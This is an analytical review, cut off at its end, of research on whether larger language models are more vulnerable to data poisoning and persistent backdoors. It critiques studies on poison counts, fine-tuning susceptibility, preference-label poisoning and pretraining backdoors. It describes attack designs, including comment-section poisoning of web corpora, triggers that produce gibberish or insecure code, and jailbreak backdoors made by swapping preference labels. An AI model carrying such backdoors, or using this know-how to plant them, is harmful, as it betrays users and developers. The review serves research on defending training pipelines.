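# Model scale and vulnerability to data poisoning and persistent backdoors

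## What data poisoning, backdoors and model scale mean

Data poisoning means placing harmful or misleading examples in the data from which a machine-learning model learns, whether on purpose or through poor curation. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first attacks to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from far more text than anyone could read, much of it from strangers on the public web. Poisoning can make such a model worse or more biased overall, or it can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word or circumstance appears in the input.

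Models keep growing, and it is not obvious whether this makes them less vulnerable to data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) describes two opposing effects. A larger model usually trains on more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but it also needs fewer examples to learn something, so the same poison could influence it more. Which effect is stronger depends partly on how "larger" and "successful attack" are defined, and researchers have defined them differently.

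### The stages of training, and who can supply the data

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its size is the number of parameters. Training changes them a little at a time. The training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so dataset size is usually measured in tokens.

Pretraining comes first and takes by far the most data. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge corpus. The resulting base model can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training turns it into one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from prompts paired with good answers. In preference training, it learns from comparisons in which people have marked the better of two answers. Some developers train a second model to predict those marks and use its predictions as a reward, while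 others adjust the language model on the pairs directly. Reinforcement learning, when it is a separate last stage, has the model attempt tasks and rewards it when an automatic check passes, such as a check that a command gives the right output. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran all these stages in this order to build small agents that work at a computer's command line. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, is part of post-training.

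Outsiders have the easiest access to pretraining. Almost anyone can put text on the web, as the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out, but that text does not automatically become training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how many web pages could carry planted text into training data through their public comment sections. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments. In simulation, 72% of the comments they inserted survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to discard poor text. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13% of pages, or roughly one in 750. That is about twice the share of documents that come from Wikipedia (0.067%) in the open corpus they used for comparison. The estimate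 rests on a single published filtering pipeline, and commercial developers may filter quite differently. Graf and colleagues also checked text in automated advertisements, and none of it got through.

Fewer people have access to the later stages of training. Hu and colleagues assume that developers curate post-training data privately and that it is clean, which is a reasonable starting point but has known gaps. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, although Souly and colleagues note that few people have studied how practical this would be. NIST adds that developers sometimes recruit large numbers of people to supply fine-tuning examples and preference judgements. Where a company trains on its users' feedback, an attacker may not need any special access. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports that one ordinary user,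 with only prompts and upvotes or downvotes, could insert false claims into a model and make it more likely to write insecure code. In reinforcement learning, *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes a backdoor that entered through the task prompts alone and, the paper claims, took 200 poisoned samples whatever the size of the dataset.

### Backdoors, and poison that needs no trigger

Suppose a prankster wants a cooking assistant to answer in rhyme whenever someone mentions a vegetable he invented. He publishes a few hundred web pages in which verse always follows the vegetable's name, and a developer's crawler collects them for training. Those pages are the poison. The vegetable's name is the trigger, the rhyming is the payload, and the link the model learns between them is the backdoor. The developer doesn't notice it because the assistant still answers questions about carrots in prose.

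Real experiments have the same structure, with payloads such as writing gibberish, complying with a request the model should refuse, or running a command on the user's machine. The trigger may be a rare string that someone has to put in the input, or ordinary text that appears there without being planted. NIST calls the trigger a "backdoor pattern", and "trojan" can mean much the same as "backdoor".

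Other poisoning attacks need no trigger. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes attacks that lower a model's overall performance from backdoors, which cause one specific misbehaviour while leaving performance on normal inputs intact. Graf and colleagues created a case between these two by planting a preference for one company over its competitor, which appears whenever a question compares them. Nobody has to activate the preference, so it counts as untriggered poisoning, even though an unrelated question would never reveal it.

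Ordinary testing reveals a general loss of quality if the loss is large enough, but it may not reveal a backdoor at all. Hu and colleagues ran the same standard benchmarks on their poisoned and clean models after pretraining. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean models 58.3%.

### Measuring whether an attack worked

Souly and colleagues use three measures for a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy is the same thing for prompts that contain a similar but wrong trigger. If the cooking assistant rhymes on 90 of 100 questions that name the invented vegetable, the attack success rate is 90%. If it also rhymes on 40 of 100 questions that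 name a vegetable with a similar spelling, near-trigger accuracy is only 60%, and the backdoor is sloppy enough that users may stumble on it. An attack success rate means little without the other two numbers, since a model that rhymed at everybody would score 100%. ("Clean accuracy" elsewhere often means how many ordinary questions a model gets right, which is a different quantity.)

Studies can also define attack success rate differently. Hu and colleagues let the model try each prompt 32 times and record a success if the payload appears at least once, because an agent in use meets the trigger repeatedly and an attacker needs the payload to appear only once. A payload with a 5% chance of appearing on each try would appear at least once in 32 independent tries about 81% of the time. A model can therefore have a high attack success rate on this measure even if it usually doesn't produce the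 payload.

To test whether a trigger makes a model produce gibberish, Souly and colleagues use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. They compare the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and count a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) uses perplexity to measure the damage from poison that has no trigger. It tests a poisoned model and a matching clean one on the same clean text, divides the poisoned model's perplexity by the clean model's, and subtracts one. If the clean model scores 10 and the poisoned one 10.5, the damage is 0.05, or 5%.

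### Poison count and poison share

If 1,000 documents in a set of one million are poisoned, the poison count is 1,000 and the poison share is 0.1%. If the set grows to one hundred million documents with the same 1,000 poisoned, the count stays the same but the share falls to 0.001%.

If an attack's success depends on the share of training documents that are poisoned, the attacker needs 100,000 poisoned documents to reach 0.1% of the second dataset, a hundred times as many as for the first. Large datasets would then be largely protected by their size. If success depends on the number of poisoned documents, the attacker needs no more of them for a larger dataset and has more places on the web to put them. Most earlier studies reported shares. Souly and colleagues argued against this practice after finding that 250 documents were enough at every model size they pretrained.

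Percentages can also make the amount of poison look smaller than it is. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, which is 100 million tokens. The percentage of documents poisoned can be much higher than the percentage of tokens, because a short comment on a long page makes the whole page count as a poisoned document but adds few poisoned tokens.

### Three comparisons that all get called "scale"

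Developers with a fixed amount of computation can use it to train a larger model or to train on more data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimated the best split and argued that the large models of its day had trained on too little text. It tested the estimate with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio became the usual meaning of "compute-optimal" or "Chinchilla-optimal" training. At this ratio, a model with 600 million parameters gets 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion gets 260 billion. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a lower ratio of 10 to 12 on its own datasets. At 10 tokens per parameter, a model would train on half as much data, so a fixed number of poisoned documents would make up twice the share.

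Under compute-optimal training, a larger model is also trained on a larger dataset, so an experimenter has to choose which of the two to vary.

| Comparison | Parameters | Clean tokens | Poison count | Poison share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size varied, data fixed | 1 billion, then 10 billion | 200 billion for both | same | same |
| Size and data growing together | 1 billion, then 10 billion | 20 billion, then 200 billion | same | ten times smaller |
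| Data varied, size fixed | 1 billion for both | 20 billion, then 200 billion | same | ten times smaller |

These can give three different answers about one attack. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the strength of an attack is

strength = n × N^a ÷ D^b

where n is the poison count, N the number of parameters and D the amount of clean data. The exponent a expresses how much more a larger model learns from each poisoned document, and b how much clean data dilutes the poison. Set both to 0.3. A model ten times larger then doubles the strength, since 10^0.3 is about 2, and ten times more clean data halves it. Someone who varies only the size finds that large models are twice as vulnerable. Someone who lets size and data grow together finds no change, and someone who varies only the data finds that large datasets protect. All three are right about the same attack.

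A flat result when size and data grow together is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that neither matters (a and b are both near zero), or that both matter and their effects cancel out. Souly and colleagues lean towards the second reading when they suggest that size may add to the effect of poison, provided that clean data dampens it at least slightly. The inference fails if clean data does not dampen it at all, so it is useful to vary the data alone. They ran some experiments of this kind, pretraining models of 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half and double the compute-optimal amount of data, and fine-tuning a model of 8 billion parameters with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples.

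Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. Bowen and colleagues (2024) likewise held the data fixed when they fine-tuned 24 models. In pretraining, holding the data fixed means that smaller models train for longer relative to their size. Hu and colleagues' smallest model gets about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. This could matter because Halder and colleagues find that the damage from untriggered poison depends on how far training has gone as well as on model size.

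When training data grows with model size, researchers must also choose whether to hold constant the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. Souly and colleagues kept the number constant, so the share fell as the models grew. Graf and colleagues kept the share constant and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so their model of 1.3 billion parameters was trained on twenty times as much poison as the one of 65 million. Only the constant-share design requires the attacker to supply more poison for a larger model.

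### How much poison, and for how long

A model's vulnerability can be measured by how much poison it takes to produce the behaviour and by how much of the behaviour remains after further training on clean data, which is called persistence. A larger model can be more vulnerable than a smaller one by one measure and less vulnerable by the other.

Graf and colleagues' planted preference did exactly this. At a poison share of 0.01%, it moved the smallest base model 9.5 percentage points towards the favoured company and the largest 18.7. Clean fine-tuning then cut the shift to 5.5 points in the smallest model and to 3.3 in the largest. The larger model had absorbed about twice the bias and ended up with less of it. (Some of that early lead may simply come from its having read twenty times more poison.)

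By contrast, Hu and colleagues' backdoor was more successful in the largest model than in the smallest. After all the clean post-training, the version with the strongest results worked on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model and 13.1% in the smallest, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries worked. They suspect that larger models retain the backdoor better through post-training. This is hard to confirm because the attack success rate was low at every size right after pretraining. The base models had not yet learned the chat format used in the test, and the backdoor appeared only after fine-tuning taught them that format. The largest model's final rate could be higher because it forgot less or because it had learned the backdoor better to begin with.

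## How many poisoned examples it takes to corrupt a model in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are small, often a few thousand examples, so a few dozen poisoned ones make up a noticeable share. Training on them also takes little compute, which has let researchers compare many more model sizes than in the pretraining experiments. In most of these comparisons, researchers give every model the same dose of poisoned data and measure how badly it behaves afterwards, not how many poisoned examples each size of model needs. More poison generally does more damage, so a larger model that behaves worse on the same dose should need fewer examples to reach a given level of bad behaviour, but the results rarely show how many fewer.

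### Two early attacks with opposite results

In an early comparison of model sizes, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested versions of T5, an older Google language model, with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each version to follow written instructions. In one attack, they tried to make the model treat any text that mentions a certain name as positive, even if the text was hostile. The training data came from ten datasets of about 500 examples each, half on sentiment and half on toxic comments. They spread 100 poisoned examples over five of these datasets, so about 2% of the training data was poisoned. After ten epochs, or passes through the training data, they tested the models on thirteen classification tasks not included in training.

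The models with 3 and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly every negative text that mentioned the name as positive. The smallest model did so less than half as often. *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) gives its rate as 40%. Wan and colleagues concluded that larger models are easier to poison.

This result alone is weak evidence of a trend. Both larger models had reached the ceiling, so the result can't show whether 11 billion parameters are worse than 3 billion, and the only evidence for the trend is the difference between the 770-million and 3-billion models. Some of the paper's other results also suggest that larger models are more vulnerable. When the poisoned examples had correct labels, which weakens the attack, 100 of them produced a misclassification rate of 55.6% in the main experiment but only 24.8% in the smallest model. Larger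 models also needed fewer epochs to reach the same rate.

The other attack was more ambitious. Its aim was to make the model fail at any task at all, from translation to summarising, whenever the name appeared. Wan and colleagues trained on 756 tasks, poisoned some of them, and tested on 119 others. This time, the largest model held up best. Its average score fell by 25.0 points when the name was in the input, while the score of the 770-million model fell by 36.9. (Even a clean model lost about 8 points, since putting a new name into a text can make the reference answer wrong.)

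It is hard to know how seriously to take that 12-point gap. When Wan and colleagues poisoned 18 tasks and repeated the training, the drop was 8 points in one run and 43.5 in another. With 36 tasks poisoned, the drops were all between 42.9 and 46 points. A 12-point difference would be unremarkable among the 18-task runs but very large among the 36-task runs. The number of poisoned examples also does not determine the outcome by itself. In the same experiments, 756 poisoned examples had almost no effect when they all belonged to two tasks, but a large effect when they covered dozens.

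### Twenty-four models and three kinds of poison

Bowen and colleagues thought that testing three models from one family, without statistical analysis, could not settle the question, so they ran a much larger comparison. The conference version, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), covers 24 open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They come from eight families (two generations of Gemma, three of Llama, two of Qwen and one of Yi), and all had already been through safety training.

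Every model trained for five epochs on 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned (0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2%). Because the total was fixed, the number and share of poisoned examples rose together, and the experiment doesn't show which of them matters. Souly and colleagues did vary the amount of clean data in fine-tuning, and found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

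Bowen and colleagues built three datasets, each for a different way that harmful data might get in:

- For harmful answers, they mixed helpful replies to dangerous requests into thousands of harmless passages from books. This imitates a customer who uses a company's fine-tuning service to strip out a model's safety training.
- For political bias, they mixed the same book passages with hostile commentary on Joe Biden, which another language model had written in the style of a partisan television channel. Nobody in this scenario means any harm. A company has simply collected lopsided news articles.
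- For the code backdoor, the clean examples showed secure web code in answer to prompts that gave one year as the date, and the poisoned examples showed code with a security hole in answer to prompts that gave the following year. This imitates an attacker who plants examples on the web and waits for a developer to collect them.

Only the code dataset contains a backdoor in the strict sense, since the other two have no trigger. Findings about "data poisoning" that rest on those two therefore concern poison without a trigger.

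To score the harmful answers, Bowen and colleagues gave each model 50 dangerous requests and had another language model rate the replies from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and a specific, convincing answer scores close to 1. They measured bias on 50 questions kept out of the training data, with scores from −1 (a persuasive case for Biden) to 1 (a persuasive case against him). For code, each model attempted 100 programming tasks once with each year, and scores run from −1 (good, secure code) to 1 (good but insecure code).

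Some models are more willing than others to answer dangerous requests even before they are poisoned. Bowen and colleagues therefore subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning from its score afterwards. They called the difference the "learned overall score", which they renamed the "learned vulnerability score" in the conference version. For example, a model that scored 0.1 before fine-tuning and 0.5 afterwards has a learned score of 0.4.

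### What the regression measures

A plain plot of learned score against size would mix up size with everything else that distinguishes one company's models from another's. If the largest models in the sample happened to come from a developer with weak safety training, size would get the blame. Bowen and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a regression of the form

learned score = family effect + dose effect + β × log N

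where N is the number of parameters. The family effect is a separate constant for each of the eight families, and the dose effect is a separate constant for each poison share. Statisticians call constants like these fixed effects. They absorb any difference that all the models of a family have in common, so that the estimate of β comes from comparing larger and smaller models of the same family at the same dose. A positive β means that the larger ones learned more of the bad behaviour.

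These are the results after the fifth epoch. The p-value is the probability of getting a slope at least this far from zero if size made no difference. The last column is the slope times the natural logarithm of 48, which is the predicted difference between models of 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Range of the score | β (standard error) | p-value | Predicted difference, 1.5 to 72 billion |
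|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0 to 1 | 0.063 (0.020) | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| Political bias | −1 to 1 | 0.040 (0.017) | 0.022 | 0.15 |
| Code backdoor | −1 to 1 | 0.024 (0.016) | 0.129 | 0.09 |

For harmful answers, the difference of 0.24 between the smallest and largest sizes is about a quarter of the whole scale. This figure assumes a natural logarithm. The paper does not state the base, and with base 10 the difference would be only 0.11. The chart of the results suggests that the logarithm is natural, because the marks on its size axis (1.3, 3.6, 9.7, 26.5 and 72 billion parameters) are each about 2.7 times the one before, which matches the natural base of 2.718. If so, each doubling of size adds about 0.04 to the harmfulness score, and a 95% interval for the difference between the smallest and largest sizes runs from roughly 0.09 to 0.40.

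The bias effect is smaller than it looks next to the effect on harmful answers, because the bias scale is twice as long. A difference of 0.15 is less than 8% of the range from −1 to 1.

The code backdoor result matters most for the question of hidden triggers, but it is the weakest. Its slope is positive after every epoch but never statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The lowest p-value was 0.056, after the second epoch. Bowen and colleagues call the evidence "inconclusive but suggestive", which seems right. Later work has sometimes been less careful. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports as a finding that a model of 72 billion parameters learned hidden backdoors much more easily than one of 1.5 billion.

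Bowen and colleagues describe their main result as larger models learning harmful behaviour "more quickly". The epoch-by-epoch figures fit this only partly. For harmful answers, β was 0.037 after one epoch and 0.062 after two, then stayed about the same. If small models were merely slower, β should eventually shrink as they caught up, but it did not within five epochs. However, the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, fell steadily to zero by the end of the fifth epoch. Training may have ended before the small models could catch up, so the data don't show whether they only start more slowly or would also level off lower.

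### The family that went the other way

Seven of the families were broadly consistent with the trend, but in Google's Gemma-2 the larger versions were less susceptible than the smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues had not predicted this, and they singled out Gemma-2 because its slope was the lowest of the eight. Every measured slope is partly due to chance, and chance is likely to have lowered the smallest of the eight, so its true value is probably less extreme than the measurement.

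They corrected for this with shrinkage, which assumes that the eight true slopes come from one bell-shaped distribution. The method estimates that distribution from the data and pulls each slope towards its middle, moving noisier slopes further. After the correction, Gemma-2's slope at the fifth epoch was −0.063 for harmful answers and −0.141 for political bias. The estimated probability that the true slope is negative was 96% for harmful answers, over 99.9% for political bias, and only 64% for the code backdoor. Another correction, which does not assume a distribution of true slopes, gave the same direction and a slope for harmful answers about twice as steep.

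So the exception is probably real, at least for the two kinds of poison without a trigger. Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger model's predictions instead of learning from text alone. The other is that the smallest Gemma-2 is unusually fragile and the larger versions are ordinary. In support of this, they note that the 2-billion-parameter version was more vulnerable than other models of about its size. Both explanations could be true, since distillation could have made the small version fragile. They tested neither, but one could test the effect of distillation by poisoning two small models that differ only in whether they learned from a larger one.

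Without Gemma-2, the relation between model size and susceptibility becomes statistically significant for all three datasets after every epoch, except for the code backdoor after the first epoch, where it is borderline. Bowen and colleagues find this worrying because other developers may not repeat whatever Google did. The result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because removing the family with the lowest slope would raise the average slope of the rest even if size had no effect. A fairer check would drop each family in turn and report how much the result changes. The exercise does show that one family out of eight can determine whether the code result is significant.

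### Whether the trend fades at lower doses

The smallest dose in these experiments was 25 poisoned examples in 5,000, or 0.5%. An attacker who plants text on the web and hopes a developer will collect it may achieve a dose hundreds or thousands of times smaller. If large models were more susceptible only at high doses, the trend would matter little in practice.

Bowen and colleagues tested whether the effect of model size depends on the poison share by adding the product of log model size and log poison share to their regression. A positive coefficient means the effect of size weakens as the poison share falls, and a negative one means it strengthens.

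The results were inconsistent across types of poisoning and epochs. After one epoch, the interaction coefficient was positive for harmful answers (0.074) and political bias (0.048), so the effect of size weakened at lower doses. For harmful answers, the interaction was not significant from the second epoch on, and by the fifth the coefficient was 0.003. For political bias, the coefficient turned negative from the third epoch, at about −0.07, which would mean that size mattered more at lower doses. The code backdoor showed no interaction in any epoch.

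The reversal for political bias may have arisen because most models come close to the maximum score at 2% poison. Size could then make little difference there, and the gap between large and small models would show up only at lower doses. Bowen and colleagues' test was exploratory and covered only a fourfold range of doses, from 0.5% to 2%. They report no general sign that the trend disappears within that range, and warn against reading more into the result. The extended version of the paper predicts that future models will be vulnerable to poison shares well below 0.5%, but the experiment did not test this.

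### Other explanations for the trend

Bowen and colleagues compared models of different sizes, but their training recipe could also have produced the differences they found. They used the same learning rate for models of 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, whereas developers usually choose lower rates for larger models. When Wan and colleagues cut the learning rate for their 3-billion-parameter model to a tenth, the misclassification rate fell from 92.8% to 29.9%. If a single rate is relatively high for large models, the recipe will make them learn more from 25 poisoned examples. An experiment that chose the best learning rate for each size on clean data before adding poison would remove this doubt.

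To save memory, Bowen and colleagues trained small additional matrices, called low-rank adapters, instead of retraining the models in full. They compressed the original parameters to 4 bits each and kept them fixed during training. The adapters had a "rank" of 16, which sets how many numbers each one contains. Bowen and colleagues argue that full fine-tuning would probably give similar results, partly because adapters roughly preserve the relative number of trainable parameters across models. Larger models do get larger adapters, but the adapters are a smaller proportion of the model. For a matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, which contains 4 million numbers, an adapter of rank 16 adds 2 × 16 × 2,000 = 64,000, or 1.6%. For a matrix with 8,000 rows and columns, it adds 256,000 numbers to 64 million, or 0.4%. A large model therefore has less freedom to change, relative to its size, than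 a small one. It is unclear whether this exaggerates the trend or hides part of it. Bowen and colleagues ask companies with more computing power to repeat the work with full fine-tuning, and point out that adapters are so common in practice that the result would be worrying in any case.

My biggest doubt would fall on the score itself, were it not for the fact that Bowen and colleagues designed it deliberately.

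The score is meant to measure how much harm a model could do, which depends on its ability as well as its willingness. A reply to a dangerous request scores well only if it is specific and convincing. If poisoning makes a small model and a large one stop refusing equally often, the large one will still get the higher learned score because it gives better answers. Some of the 0.24 could therefore reflect greater competence rather than a difference in how much each model learned from the poison. Separate refusal rates for each model size would show how much.

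A smaller problem is that the appendix's formula for the code score conflicts with the text. The formula multiplies a security term (plus or minus 0.5) by the code's quality minus three, with quality rated from one to five. Very bad secure code then gets the same top score as excellent insecure code, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. According to the text, useless code scores zero, so the formula may just be a misprint. If the scoring did follow the formula, it would distort the results most for small models, which tend to write the worst code.

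The learned score compares a poisoned model with the same model before any fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety training. Bowen and colleagues saw this when OpenAI's checks rejected a version of GPT-4o mini that they had trained on book passages with no poison. If larger models lose more of their safety training this way, the regression will count that loss as susceptibility to poison. Subtracting the score of a model fine-tuned on the clean dataset would have separated this loss from the effect of the poison.

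Finally, the paper is inconsistent about its standard errors. According to the text, they allow for similarities between results from the same model, but according to the caption of the results table, they allow for similarities within a whole model family. If the caption is right, the analysis has only eight independent groups, and the usual formulas understate uncertainty with so few. A common correction, which uses a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, would raise the p-value for harmful answers from 0.001 to about 0.015 and the one for political bias from 0.022 to about 0.06, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold.

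Even with these caveats, the finding for harmful answers looks fairly solid as a description of what happens when people fine-tune open models with the usual low-compute methods. It is less certain that this happens because large models learn more from each example. Bowen and colleagues mention this explanation, but also the possibility that fine-tuning removes safety training more easily from large models. They suggest comparing the size trend for harmful behaviour with the trend for some harmless behaviour. If the two were equally steep, safety training would explain little of the trend for harmful behaviour.

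### OpenAI's models in 2024

Bowen and colleagues also used OpenAI's commercial service to fine-tune four closed models, all now several generations old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 moderately picked up the habit of giving harmful answers, while OpenAI's checks disabled the versions of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o poisoned for that test. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for political bias. Only GPT-4o mini learned the code backdoor, and it did so moderately and at the highest dose of poisoned data.

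OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, so their results cannot show whether the trend continues. If anything, the backdoor result is evidence against it, because the only model that learned the backdoor was among the smaller ones, judging by its name and price.

### Poisoned preference data

All the experiments so far poisoned examples of what to write. An attacker can also poison preference training by tampering with the labels that show which of two answers is better. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters in *PoisonBench*, training them directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model to predict the labels.

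The experiments used two attacks, both with a trigger. In the insertion attack, 3% of the pairs taught the model to mention a particular company or political topic. Success is measured as the percentage-point rise in how often the model mentions the target, compared with a model trained on clean data. In the degradation attack, 5% of the pairs rewarded answers that were worse in some respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. Success is measured as the fall in quality when the trigger appears, as rated by another model. Six model families were tested at more than one size, and the table gives the average success for the smallest and largest version of each.

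| Family | Smallest and largest version | Insertion | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2 and 9 billion | 10.6, then 8.9 | 20.1, then 24.9 |
| Llama 2 | 7 and 13 billion | 66.9, then 12.0 | 20.2, then 24.0 |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | 9.7, then 15.0 | 13.1, then 17.3 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 4 and 14 billion | 36.8, then 81.9 | 24.5, then 28.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 and 32 billion | 8.0, then 54.0 | 16.3, then 33.5 |
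| Yi 1.5 | 6 and 9 billion | 2.3, then 0.7 | 24.1, then 26.9 |

Insertion worked better on the larger version in three model families and worse in the other three, so Fu and colleagues call the influence of size mixed. Across the six sizes of Qwen 2.5, success rose and fell, peaking at 14 billion parameters. The choice of target and trigger mattered far more than size. With one target, changing only the trigger moved the success rate in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from about 5% to 97%.

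Vulnerability to degradation rises with size much more regularly. The larger version was more vulnerable in all six families, and in Qwen 2.5 success rose at every step from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues do not draw attention to this pattern. If size made no difference and the families were independent, the larger model would be more vulnerable in all five of the two-version families only 1 time in 32. Gemma-2 also follows the pattern, so its resistance in the experiments of Bowen and colleagues does not seem to be a general property of the family. However, a caveat similar to the earlier one applies, because success is measured as a fall from the quality of a clean model, and a better model has further to fall. If a large and a small model ended up giving equally poor answers, the large one would show a larger drop.

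Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied preference training that uses a reward model. They aimed to create a backdoor that would make the model comply with any harmful request. In the poisoned pairs, the prompt contained the trigger and the labels for the safer and the more harmful answer were swapped.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. A clean one picks the safer answer about 75% of the time. With 212 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the data, that rate fell to 42.5% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model and 45.1% for a 13-billion-parameter one when the trigger was present. At higher poisoning rates, neither size was consistently more vulnerable. Getting the backdoor into the language model itself took about ten times as much poisoned data, 5% or roughly 2,100 examples, at both sizes.

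Rando and Tramèr's experiment could hardly have detected an effect of size on robustness, though they conclude that there is none. The larger model is less than twice the size of the smaller, and even Bowen and colleagues' steepest slope would predict a difference of only 0.04 between them. Both language models also learned from reward models of 7 billion parameters, so this part of the experiment varied the size of the language model but not of the reward model.

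Rando and Tramèr varied the number of epochs of reinforcement learning, which bears on whether the count or the share of poisoned examples matters. With 3% poison, the attack failed after one epoch. After two it worked, but less well than 5% poison did after one, even though the language model had seen more poisoned prompts. They take this as a sign that the share matters more than the count, the reverse of what Souly and colleagues found in supervised fine-tuning. But the extra epoch didn't change the reward model, which had still been trained on only 3% poison. With the trigger present, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on 3% poison scored the safer answer higher 38.2% of the time, compared with 28.2% for one trained on 5%, so the language model was learning from a weaker version of the attack in both epochs.

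## Whether more clean training data dilutes the poison in pretraining

Earlier studies of pretraining attacks measured the attacker's control as a share of the corpus. Souly and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2024), who poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, and Carlini and colleagues (2023), who argued that someone tampering with Wikipedia could corrupt about 0.27% of a typical open corpus. If an attack needs a fixed share, larger models are safer because they train on more data. Under compute-optimal training, 0.1% of the data is about 7,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each for a model with 600 million parameters, and about 155,000 for one with 13 billion.

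Zhang and colleagues' experiment could not test this assumption. They trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so a given share of poison always meant the same poison count.

### Seventy-two models and three doses

Souly and colleagues increased the training data with model size but kept the number of poisoned documents fixed. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents placed at random in the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of data. With three poison counts and three random seeds for each of the eight combinations of model size and data amount, they trained 72 models.

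Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned into random tokens after the trigger, which trained the model to produce gibberish when it saw the trigger. This attack is crude, but its effect is visible in a base model, so the researchers could track the backdoor throughout pretraining. They could not have done that with a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because a base model has not yet learned to refuse them.

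To measure the rise in perplexity, they had each model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger at the end. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) ÷ T)

where p₁ is the probability that the model gives to the first token, p₂ to the second, and so on. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely options each time. Ordinary continuations scored below about 50. Gibberish scores in the hundreds, since almost any token could come next.

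The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, which contain about 420,000 tokens. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, well above the threshold of 50. The last column shows how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to make up the same share of the training data as in the successful attack on the smallest model.

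| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

These results contradict the assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data. One hundred poisoned documents were too few for the smallest model, so a fixed share would require more than 2,100 for the largest, but 250 were enough.

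It is less clear how constant the "near-constant" number of poisoned documents is. Because the experiments tested only three amounts, the final results show only that the number needed was between 100 and 250 at every model size. That number could have risen from 110 in the smallest model to 240 in the largest and produced the same successes and failures.

Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts of perplexity during training that show when each model began to produce gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the 600-million-parameter model did so about 75% of the way through training, after seeing roughly 190 of them. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models did so at 55% to 60%, after about 140 to 150, and the 2-billion-parameter model was first, after about 110. The smallest model also ended with the smallest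 rise in perplexity, about 240 compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest. But with 500 poisoned documents, the four curves overlap almost completely. The smallest model may have needed slightly more poison than the others, but there is no steady trend with size.

The point at which the final curve rises probably matters more than its height, because a model whose perplexity has gone up by 240 is already writing nonsense, and a rise of 450 does not make the attack twice as successful.

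### Changing only the amount of clean data

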